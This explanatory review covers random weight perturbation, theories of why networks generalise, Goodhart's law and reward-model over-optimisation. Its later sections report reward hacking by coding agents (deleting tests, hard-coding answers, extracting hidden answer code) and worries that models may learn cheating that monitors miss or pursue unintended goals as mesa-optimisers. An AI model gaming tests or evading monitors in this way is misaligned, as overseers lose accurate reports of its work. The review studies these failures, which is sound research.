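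To explain the difference, they used an unusually simple form of training that adds one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state at each layer, whatever the question. Over 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as the 74.5% reached by a standard fine-tuning method. They then measured how far they could scale or rotate each trained adjustment before it lost half of its effect. If they could change it a lot, many different adjustments would work, and random noise should be more likely to produce one. In the quarter of model and behaviour combinations that tolerated the most change, their search found experts for 17%. In the quarter that tolerated the least, it found none.

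This is only a correlation, with experts in 12 of 162 combinations, but it helps reconcile the two explanations. With either fixed random numbers added to the token scores or fixed adjustments inside the network, the original model still computes each answer. If the model already has an ability that it does not use reliably, a small change of either kind can bring it out.

### How much the choice contributes

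RandOpt perturbs the weights at random but selects among the resulting variants non-randomly, keeping one in 100. This selection can make any property at most 100 times as common among the chosen variants as among the random ones, which is about 6.6 bits in the units used earlier. If nearly all the chosen variants have some ability, at least about one in 100 of the random variants must have had it too. The method therefore depends on pretraining, because around untrained weights, variants that can solve maths problems are far too rare for 5,000 guesses to find.

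Selection also needs variants that stay the same from one question to the next, which is the retention condition from the start of the report. Dufour and colleagues prove that if the noise is drawn afresh for every question, choosing the variants with the best earlier scores has no effect on later answers. Plain sampling does not meet the retention condition, so it can benefit from voting but not from this kind of selection.

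Selection sometimes raises a model's score without making it better at the task. The three-billion-weight Qwen model classified 7.0% of chemical reactions correctly. With either kind of noise, selection and voting raised this to 31.9%, exactly the score from always naming the most common type of reaction.

RandOpt also stops after one round, so no guess builds on an earlier success. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) compared random weight noise with evolution strategies, a search that keeps its gains. They asked models with 20 to 32 billion weights to write programs for mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and judged each method only by its best program. On the circle problem, evolution strategies raised the average quality of the programs, but their best program was worse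 than the best one found with random noise alone. Ordinary sampling from the unmodified model did better than either.

The most successful method kept the best program found so far and prompted the unmodified model to improve it. It beat the best published result on the circle problem by a few parts in a billion, in under five hours. However, it had no significant advantage over the other methods tested on a problem about sets of whole numbers.

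## Whether the search method decides how well a network generalises

A network generalises if it does well on new examples. Some RandOpt variants did very well on the 200 problems used to select them, but no better than other variants on new problems. Ordinary training has the same weakness, since it also relies on a limited set of examples.

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, fitted small networks to 11 training examples while deliberately training them to fail on five test examples. They also found that a larger image network could classify its whole training set correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training rarely finds such bad solutions, even though they exist. Selecting for fit can't explain this, because it doesn't distinguish between networks that fit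 equally well, so something else must make the good ones more likely.

### Two explanations

One explanation is the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach some solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even though that preference isn't part of the objective. Suppose the training data consist of one example of class A at position 1 on a line and one of class B at position 5. Any threshold between 1 and 5 classifies both correctly. With the usual classification loss, gradient descent moves towards a threshold of 3, which is as far as possible from both examples. If the true boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap, a threshold of 3 misses it by 1 on average, compared with 1.33 for a threshold drawn at random from the gap. In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin whenever a linear classifier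 can separate the classes.

Step length can also bias which solutions the search finds. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent overshoots in any quadratic valley with a curvature above 20, so it cannot settle there even if the training loss at the bottom is zero. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that links such instabilities to flatter solutions. Flat solutions tend to generalise better than sharp ones, although researchers have found counterexamples.

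The other explanation is the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed. It holds that if you draw weights at random from a fixed distribution and keep only the networks that fit the training data, most of the networks you keep will generalise well. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are common among the networks that fit. Guess and check, which draws weights at random until a network fits, would find them too.

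The search method may matter little to how well a network generalises, because many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. In 2019 Pérez and colleagues found that networks with random weights compute simple functions much more often than complicated ones. If the function that solves a task is also fairly simple, a large share of the weight settings that fit the training data may compute it.

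### The cost of guess and check

Guess and check tests the volume hypothesis directly, but it is feasible only for tiny tasks. A random yes-or-no function gives the right answer to each example with probability 1/2, so it fits all m examples with probability 2^−m. For 16 examples, that is one in 65,536. At a billion guesses a second, the average wait for a fit is about four seconds for 32 examples, 585 years for 64, and 4 × 10^13 years for 100. With ten classes instead of two, the probability falls to 10^−m.

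Real networks fit simple tasks more often than random functions do. But many random networks give the same answer to every input, which can make them worse than a random function on very small training sets.

If the right function is common enough, guess and check does generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise theoretical work on how much data it needs. In a simple version of the argument, let p be the probability that a single draw computes the right function. A network that errs on more than a fraction ε of all inputs fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over possible training sets, the chance that guess and check returns such a network is therefore at most

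(1 − ε)^m / p.

If p is one in 1,000, then with 100 examples the chance that the error rate exceeds 10% is less than 3%. If p is one in a million, 166 examples are enough to keep that chance below 3%. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of guesses grows in proportion to 1/p. But the formula does not give the size of p for real tasks, and if p is as small as 2^−m the limit is useless.

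### Experiments with up to 32 images

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights. The network had to tell apart two classes of image, either handwritten digits from MNIST or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, using between two and 32 training images. Guess and check drew every weight from between −1 and 1. Chiang and colleagues reported that the networks it found had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and much better than that of linear classifiers.

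On larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two methods that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other searches at random near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as gradient descent. They acknowledge that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because both methods keep partial gains. An earlier experiment in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* has the same limitation. It trained one image network with 13 methods, two of them without gradients, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model.

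The guess-and-check result also depends on how one compares the networks. Multiplying the weights of one layer by ten makes LeNet's answers more confident and lowers the loss, without changing any answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights before calculating the loss, and compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. In their slides on the work, they say that stochastic gradient descent would do "much much better" without grouping networks by loss, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. The comparison leaves out one of the main differences between the methods, that gradient descent reaches low losses far more often.

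Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the result depended on how the starting weights were chosen. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard method of choosing the starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because changing the scale of a layer does not change the network's classifications.

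Large starting weights make a network very confident. Once it classifies every training image correctly, its loss is low and the gradient almost vanishes, so training stops with a narrow margin. With smaller starting weights, gradient descent keeps widening the margin. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved almost all of them on new images.

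Some of this advantage comes from the objective rather than the search method, since guess and check accepts the first network with no errors, whereas gradient descent keeps lowering the loss. But the objective can't explain all of it, because after a single pass through the data, gradient descent had losses similar to those of guess and check and still generalised better at the same loss.

The architecture matters too. A function that fits the 16 training images and answers at random on all others would average 50%. The typical network that fit those images scored 33 points more, and well-initialised gradient descent added another 13.5 points. So most of the improvement over chance did not need gradient descent, although guess and check made more than four times as many errors as gradient descent.

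Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width (the number of units in each layer) and depth (the number of layers), using LeNet and two other architectures. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but width made little difference with guess and check. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess and check, and either worse or equally well with gradient descent. Peleg and Hein do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks often do very well with enough data.

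### Proofs about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about guess and check in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. There are too few sums to determine every entry, so many tables fit them. The true table has low rank, meaning its rows follow only a few patterns. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is 2, 4 and the second row starts with 3, its second number must be 6.

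The network represents the table as a product of d matrices,

W = W_d × ... × W_2 × W_1,

where d is the depth and the size of the inner matrices is the width. Some versions also apply a fixed function to the numbers between layers.

At a fixed depth, guess and check gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. Each entry of W is a sum of k random terms, so for large k the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing that three entries are 2, 4 and 3 then doesn't help predict the fourth.

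Earlier work had proved that gradient descent finds a good solution in one such case, a linear network with two layers and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues say their theorem is therefore the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent. But the proof for gradient descent requires extremely small starting weights, and doubling the width reduces their allowed variance by a factor of more than 10,000. Starting weights therefore matter here, as they did for Peleg and Hein.

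With a fixed width, guess and check improves as the depth d grows, and its chance of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound when many matrices are multiplied. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers stretch it about 58 times as much. A deep product is therefore close to rank one before any data is used.

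This second theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, and deep random networks tend to produce rank-one tables. The architecture helps here because its bias matches the task. If the true table had many unrelated rows, the same bias would hinder generalisation, so the theorem gives little reason to expect every deep network to generalise under guess and check.

In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, guess and check behaved as the theorems predict. Gradient descent did well at all widths with two of the three functions tested between layers, and somewhat less well with the third, which the theory does not cover. The theorems apply only to networks above an unspecified width or depth.

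### Counting the networks that fit

Guess and check cannot handle hundreds of images, but physicists have methods for estimating how common a rare state is without waiting for it to turn up by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, adapted such a method to neural networks. At a low training loss, the typical network in their experiments generalised as well as or better than one trained by stochastic gradient descent. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), a smaller study, had reported a similar advantage for typical networks that fit their training data.

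Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results contradict Peleg and Hein's because the studies used different amounts of data. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Each weight in their networks could only be +1 or −1, which made it possible to count settings, but even the smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

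They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that visits rare and common kinds of network equally often. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At each step, the algorithm flips a few weights and accepts the move to a new pair (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)).

The algorithm accepts every move to a rarer kind of network and rejects many moves to a more common kind. Since the true number of each kind is unknown, it starts with equal estimates and raises the estimate for whichever kind it is visiting. Once the walk visits all kinds about equally often, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments. The final estimates show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit all the training images. The longest run took 645 hours.

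The table shows average accuracies on new images for three networks. The last column is the error rate of the typical fitting network divided by that of gradient descent.

| Images | Training set size | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 29.6% | 57.8% | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 68.6% | 82.0% | 13.4 | 1.7 |
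| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 87.7% | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 32.5% | 57.9% | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 61.9% | 75.6% | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.0% | 75.7% | 8.7 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks as the training data grow. They made 12 comparisons for each increase in data, covering three networks, two image sets, and gradient descent with and without random batches. The gap narrowed in all 12 when the data grew from 30 to 300 images, but in only eight when they grew from 300 to 600. With 600 images, gradient learning still led in every comparison, by 5 to 14 points.

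The strength of this trend depends on the measure. With 30 images, the typical fitting network achieved 44% of gradient descent's improvement over the 10% expected from random answers, and with 600 images it achieved 85%. But gaps in percentage points tend to narrow as any two methods approach a perfect score. Measured by errors, gradient descent's advantage shrank on Fashion-MNIST but grew on MNIST. The results support the view that data and architecture account for more of a network's ability to generalise as training sets grow, but they don't show that the search method stops mattering.

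Data size may not fully explain the earlier disagreement either, because the studies also differ in which networks they select. Yang and colleagues selected networks with low training loss, while Peleg and Hein, using guess and check, required only correct answers. Networks with lower losses tend to have wider margins, so this difference might matter as much as the amount of data.

The effects of width and depth also vary between studies, as the next table shows for typical networks that fit the data.

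| Study | Greater width | Greater depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |

Any simple rule about how width or depth affects generalisation would be premature. Adding layers changes which functions are common among random networks, and whether that helps depends on the task and on how one scales the weights.

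Gradient descent can also be the worse method. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* argues that gradient-based methods can lower the loss too quickly in such cases and trap the network in a solution that does not generalise. It compares this to a liquid cooling so fast that it forms a glass instead of a crystal. Among networks that fit the training data, typical ones had an especially large advantage in grokking cases.

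### From small networks to large ones

For networks of practical size, nobody can run guess and check or count all the settings that fit. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the share of weight space around one trained network that behaves almost identically to it. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million weights, they put the chance of a random draw landing in this region at about one in 10^360,000,000. The true chance is probably higher, because their method tends to underestimate the size of such regions. Many other regions may also contain language models that are just as good. But no plausible correction would make guess and check practical, even for a model this small.

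Scherlis and Belrose found some support for a version of the volume hypothesis in an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and another to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting the training data. The region around the second copy was smaller, as the hypothesis predicts. The worse solution was therefore rarer, but the comparison does not measure how likely gradient descent is to find either one. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not draw networks that fit the data strictly in proportion to their volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines which broad region training reaches, while the optimiser influences where in that region it ends up.

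The optimiser clearly explains how training finds a network that fits the training data. A random function would fit Pakman and colleagues' 600 images with probability 10^−600, while gradient descent fits them routinely. The architecture and the data may largely determine which fitting network it finds, but Peleg and Hein's experiments show that the starting weights and the search method can also make a large difference. Counting the networks that fit is therefore not enough to predict which one training will produce, and the same problem affects counting arguments about AI goals.

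These results apply only partly to large language models. Pakman and colleagues studied networks with at most about 152,000 weights, each with two possible values, and present their work as a study of basic geometry rather than a model of large-scale training. Language models have billions of continuous weights, and pretraining usually ends well before they predict every word of their training text correctly, so it does not choose among weights that fit the data perfectly. The success of random guessing near pretrained weights does not show that the results carry over, because gradient descent had already found that region. A more relevant test would train a large model from the same untrained weights to the same training loss, once with gradient descent and once with another method, and compare how well the two versions generalise.

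## When the selected score is not the intended goal

Training lowers a network's loss on its training examples, but people want the network to do well on new ones. The training loss is a proxy, a measured score that stands in for the outcome people want. Most optimisation relies on proxies. For example, a plant breeder weighs one harvest, and a software company counts the tests a program passes.

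Selection raises the proxy, but it raises the intended outcome only to the extent that the two are correlated. By Price's equation, one round of copying changes the average value by Cov(w, V)/w̄, where V is a candidate's value on the intended outcome, w is its number of copies, and w̄ is the average of w. The proxy affects the average value only through its influence on w.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a stronger statement of the problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How far this is true depends on the errors in the measure.

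### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose each candidate has a value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. We draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest U.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is 3.24 on average. U has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. A formula in the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected value at any score u:

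E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner has a value of about 2.29. Selecting on V directly would have given 3.24.

Selecting by the proxy therefore achieves 71% of the available gain, matching the correlation of 0.71 between U and V. If the error had a variance of 9, the correlation would fall to 0.32. The winner would then score about 10.3 but have a value of only 1.0, so a higher winning score does not always mean a better winner. The same effect explains why some top-scoring RandOpt variants lost much of their lead on new problems.

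When errors are normally distributed, more selection still helps. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of a million has a true value of 3.44, compared with 2.29 for the top scorer out of 1,000. The gains come slowly because, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the highest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N).

### Rare but very large errors

A second proxy is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000. Its error on the remaining one is at least 100, and errors twice as large are half as common. The table shows the average value of the winner.

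| Candidates | Selecting on value itself | Normal errors | Rare, very large errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 candidates, the second proxy is clearly better than the first. With 10,000, the pool almost certainly contains a candidate with a very large error under the second proxy, and that candidate is selected even though its value is no better than average. A test with only 100 candidates would therefore have favoured the second proxy, despite its failure at 10,000.

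The most likely explanation of an extreme score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, a high score usually comes from a good candidate and a lucky error together, because two moderately large numbers are much more likely than one enormous one. When huge errors are more common than huge values, a huge score is almost always due to error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They considered all candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t and let t rise. The average value of these candidates falls back to the average of the whole pool under three conditions:

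- Value and error are independent, and value has a finite average.
- The errors are heavy-tailed in the sense that when two of them add up to a very large number, one of the two nearly always accounts for it.
- High values become rarer than equally large errors, by a factor that grows faster than t.

By contrast, they also proved that raising the threshold raises average value without limit if value has no upper limit and independent errors have thinner tails than an exponential distribution.

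Errors with exponential tails lie between these cases. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied values with an upper limit. As the number of candidates grows, the selected value approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if the tails are heavier. In the example with normal values, errors with exponential tails (a Laplace distribution with variance 1) would make the selected value level off at 1.41.

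Whether the score's errors are independent of candidates' true quality matters as much as the tails of the error distribution. If bad candidates have the most variable scores, the very highest scores go to bad candidates, even if every error is normal and averages zero. Gui and colleagues show that selection can then do worse than a random choice. In one of their simulated failures, the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

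Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the errors have variance 4 for candidates with values between −1 and 1, and all other scores are exact. As selection gets stronger, the average value approaches 1, rather than returning to 0 as they state, because candidates with values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. Their broader point still holds, since the average value stops rising even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value.

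### Penalties for moving too far

These results matter for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so developers often add a penalty for moving the language model far from its original version. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the formula that Hledík and colleagues used for genetic information. Here it compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to each answer, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms) instead of bits.

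Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose that the original model's answers earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new model could behave the same way, except that one in 100,000 of its answers earns a reward above a million. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. Almost all its answers are as good as before, so value hardly changes.

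The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out. But Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the reward can cause other errors, such as a trading program ignoring very large losses.

### When optimisation breaks the score

In the cases so far, selection has only picked out errors already in the pool. Cumulative selection can also build up an error over many rounds, because variants that benefit from a flaw in the score leave more copies, and some of those copies benefit from it even more. A candidate can also interfere with the scoring.

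Both kinds of failure occurred with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them. Its fitness score is the number of tests a program passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to repair a sorting program using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

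In another experiment, the scoring code compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and the others in its generation, although they were clearly broken.

A better set of tests would have caught the empty list. The deletion did more damage because it made the score useless for every program, including ordinary ones that had previously been scored accurately. Researchers eventually solved these problems by changing the score or banning certain actions. Lehman and colleagues collected such cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows how scores fail but not how often.

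### Measurements with reward models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between three million and three billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

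The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted two curves to the gold score:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

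Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it had about the same effect as stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

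The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Independent normal errors would only have made the gains smaller. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and found mostly light ones. They suspect instead that error and value are related, because features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They could not rule out that a stronger search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

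Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 8,192 answers to each question. They asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in value is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of values, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Raising K beyond the second term cannot increase this limit, and risks over-optimisation.

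The formula implies that more data helps slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In the experiments, the highest gold score also grew roughly as √(ln M), though for the smallest proxy model, growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to choose the best number of answers for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would not know this number and could do worse.

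Over-optimisation also occurs when a language model does the grading. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights to answer medical questions, using a weaker judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. The stronger judge's score then fell, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

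The stronger judge is also a model and makes errors. A constant bias could explain why the two scores differed, but not why one fell as the other rose. The trained model's answers had become more uniform and template-like, which supports the view that it was exploiting the criteria.

Such declines are far from universal. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model gave the best results when choosing between two candidates, and results fell by about six percentage points when it chose among 32. Three others made results worse even with two candidates. The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, although a test with 32 answers per question cannot reveal errors that appear only once in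 thousands of answers.

### Reward hacking by coding agents

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. In programming, the reward usually comes from automated tests. Known hacks include deleting the tests, hard-coding answers for the test inputs, and making the program exit early and report success. GenProg's programs did similar things, but today's coding agents are language models that can read the tests and work on a task for hours.

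*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks. In a database task, the visible tests checked each command separately, and the hidden tests combined them, as the written specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gaps between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more attempts did not reliably close them.

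Some of these programs cheated, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored answers to the visible tests. But a program that doesn't cheat can also fail hidden tests when its features have to work together. SpecBench therefore measures how far the visible score overstates quality, and only part of that gap comes from cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise does not count a failed hidden test as proof of hacking.

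*Countdown-Code* trained models in a simple setting where they could hack the reward, then gave them ordinary programming problems and used a separate judge to confirm cheating. After reinforcement learning, the judge classed 41% of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests as hacks. Reward hacking learned from one flawed score can therefore carry over to other tasks.

The amount of hacking varies greatly with the model and the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games so that software could detect when a model used them. A model's behaviour with one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has since extended the method to 89 coding tasks, which are closer to how people use agents.

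Reward hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
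| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other benchmark results and long-term trends, METR also thinks the model's real abilities were not far beyond its rivals'. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

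### Keeping score and goal close

Despite these failures, most useful AI systems came from optimising a proxy. Language models learn by predicting text, which is not what most people use them for. RandOpt improved several models on new problems by selecting on 200 others. Even in the experiments with reward models and rubrics, early training also improved results on the stronger measure.

More accurate scores improve selection. In the example with normal errors, averaging four scores with independent errors would raise the value of the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.90. Reaching 2.90 with a single score would take about 30,000 candidates. Averaging helps much less if the four scores share the same errors, as similar reward models might.

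Clearer tasks may also help. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three coding agents it tested, and far more of it on ambiguous problems. Newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones on the same benchmark, although they may now hack on harder tasks outside the benchmark instead.

Yang and colleagues tried to make their rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. On the science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. But ordinary training had peaked at 67.5% around step 200, so stopping there would have worked better. To stop at the right time, developers need a better measure than the proxy. They can often afford one for occasional checks, even when it costs too much to use at every step. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as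 much as the cheap one.

Choosing from fewer candidates gives some protection even without a better measure, because the highest-scoring of N candidates is at most N times as likely as a random candidate to be of any given kind. If one candidate in a million is disastrous, the highest-scoring of 1,000 is disastrous at most once in 1,000 choices, and the highest-scoring of ten at most once in 100,000. The gain is also smaller, though. In the example with normal errors, it is 1.09 with ten candidates and 2.29 with 1,000.

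Developers can choose the limit by checking a sample of candidates against correct answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to set a limit for each combination of reward model and task, and the other half to test it. In the six combinations with bad high-scoring candidates, the limits raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The average gain across all 65 combinations was under one percentage point, because most needed no limit.

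In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character training, which teaches a model to act on stated rules or values, did not prevent reward hacking. After this training, the model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could hack, and it still learned to cheat on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

A separate check stays reliable only if selection does not also act on it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. To stop them from evolving faster replication, Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication in the main population sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to respond to the test's inputs by not replicating, and so they passed.

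Ofria's rule removed the fast replicators that the test detected and left the rest, so the organisms did not need to understand the test to evade it. When he made the test inputs resemble normal ones, organisms evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, which let some of them pass.

METR raises a similar concern about language models. It was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models cheat much less, they may have become more honest, or training may have favoured cheating that the monitors miss. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot show which happened, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Ofria eventually solved his problem by tracking replication in the main population itself and removing any organism that copied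 itself faster than its ancestors.

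## Whether selection produces systems that pursue goals

Ofria's digital organisms evaded his test without understanding it. Some researchers expect selection through training to produce very different systems, which could predict a test and plan around it.

That expectation combines three claims: training finds systems that score well, some of those systems plan, and the ones that plan pursue goals people didn't intend. Earlier sections gave plenty of evidence that training raises scores. But a system can score well from habits alone, without planning, and a system that plans expertly can be pursuing the goal its developers intended, so the claims about planning and about goals each need separate evidence.

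### Why search can beat stored habits

A learned optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a system a "mesa-optimizer" if it also contains an explicit objective for ranking possible actions or plans.

Their main argument for expecting learned optimisers counts selection in bits. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response, and training can supply P bits of selection in total. If training spends everything on stored responses, each situation gets P/N bits. Training could instead spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. The total for each situation is then

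(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose it takes 500 bits to build a procedure that supplies 20.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Stored responses only | With a search procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 bits each | 70 bits each |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.5 |

Search does better once N exceeds f(x)/x, which is 25 here. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It assumes that no two situations share a solution, and that the search procedure takes the same effort to build however many situations there are. Real situations usually overlap. A chess player who has learned to look for knight forks can do so in many positions, so the effective N is much smaller than the number of positions.

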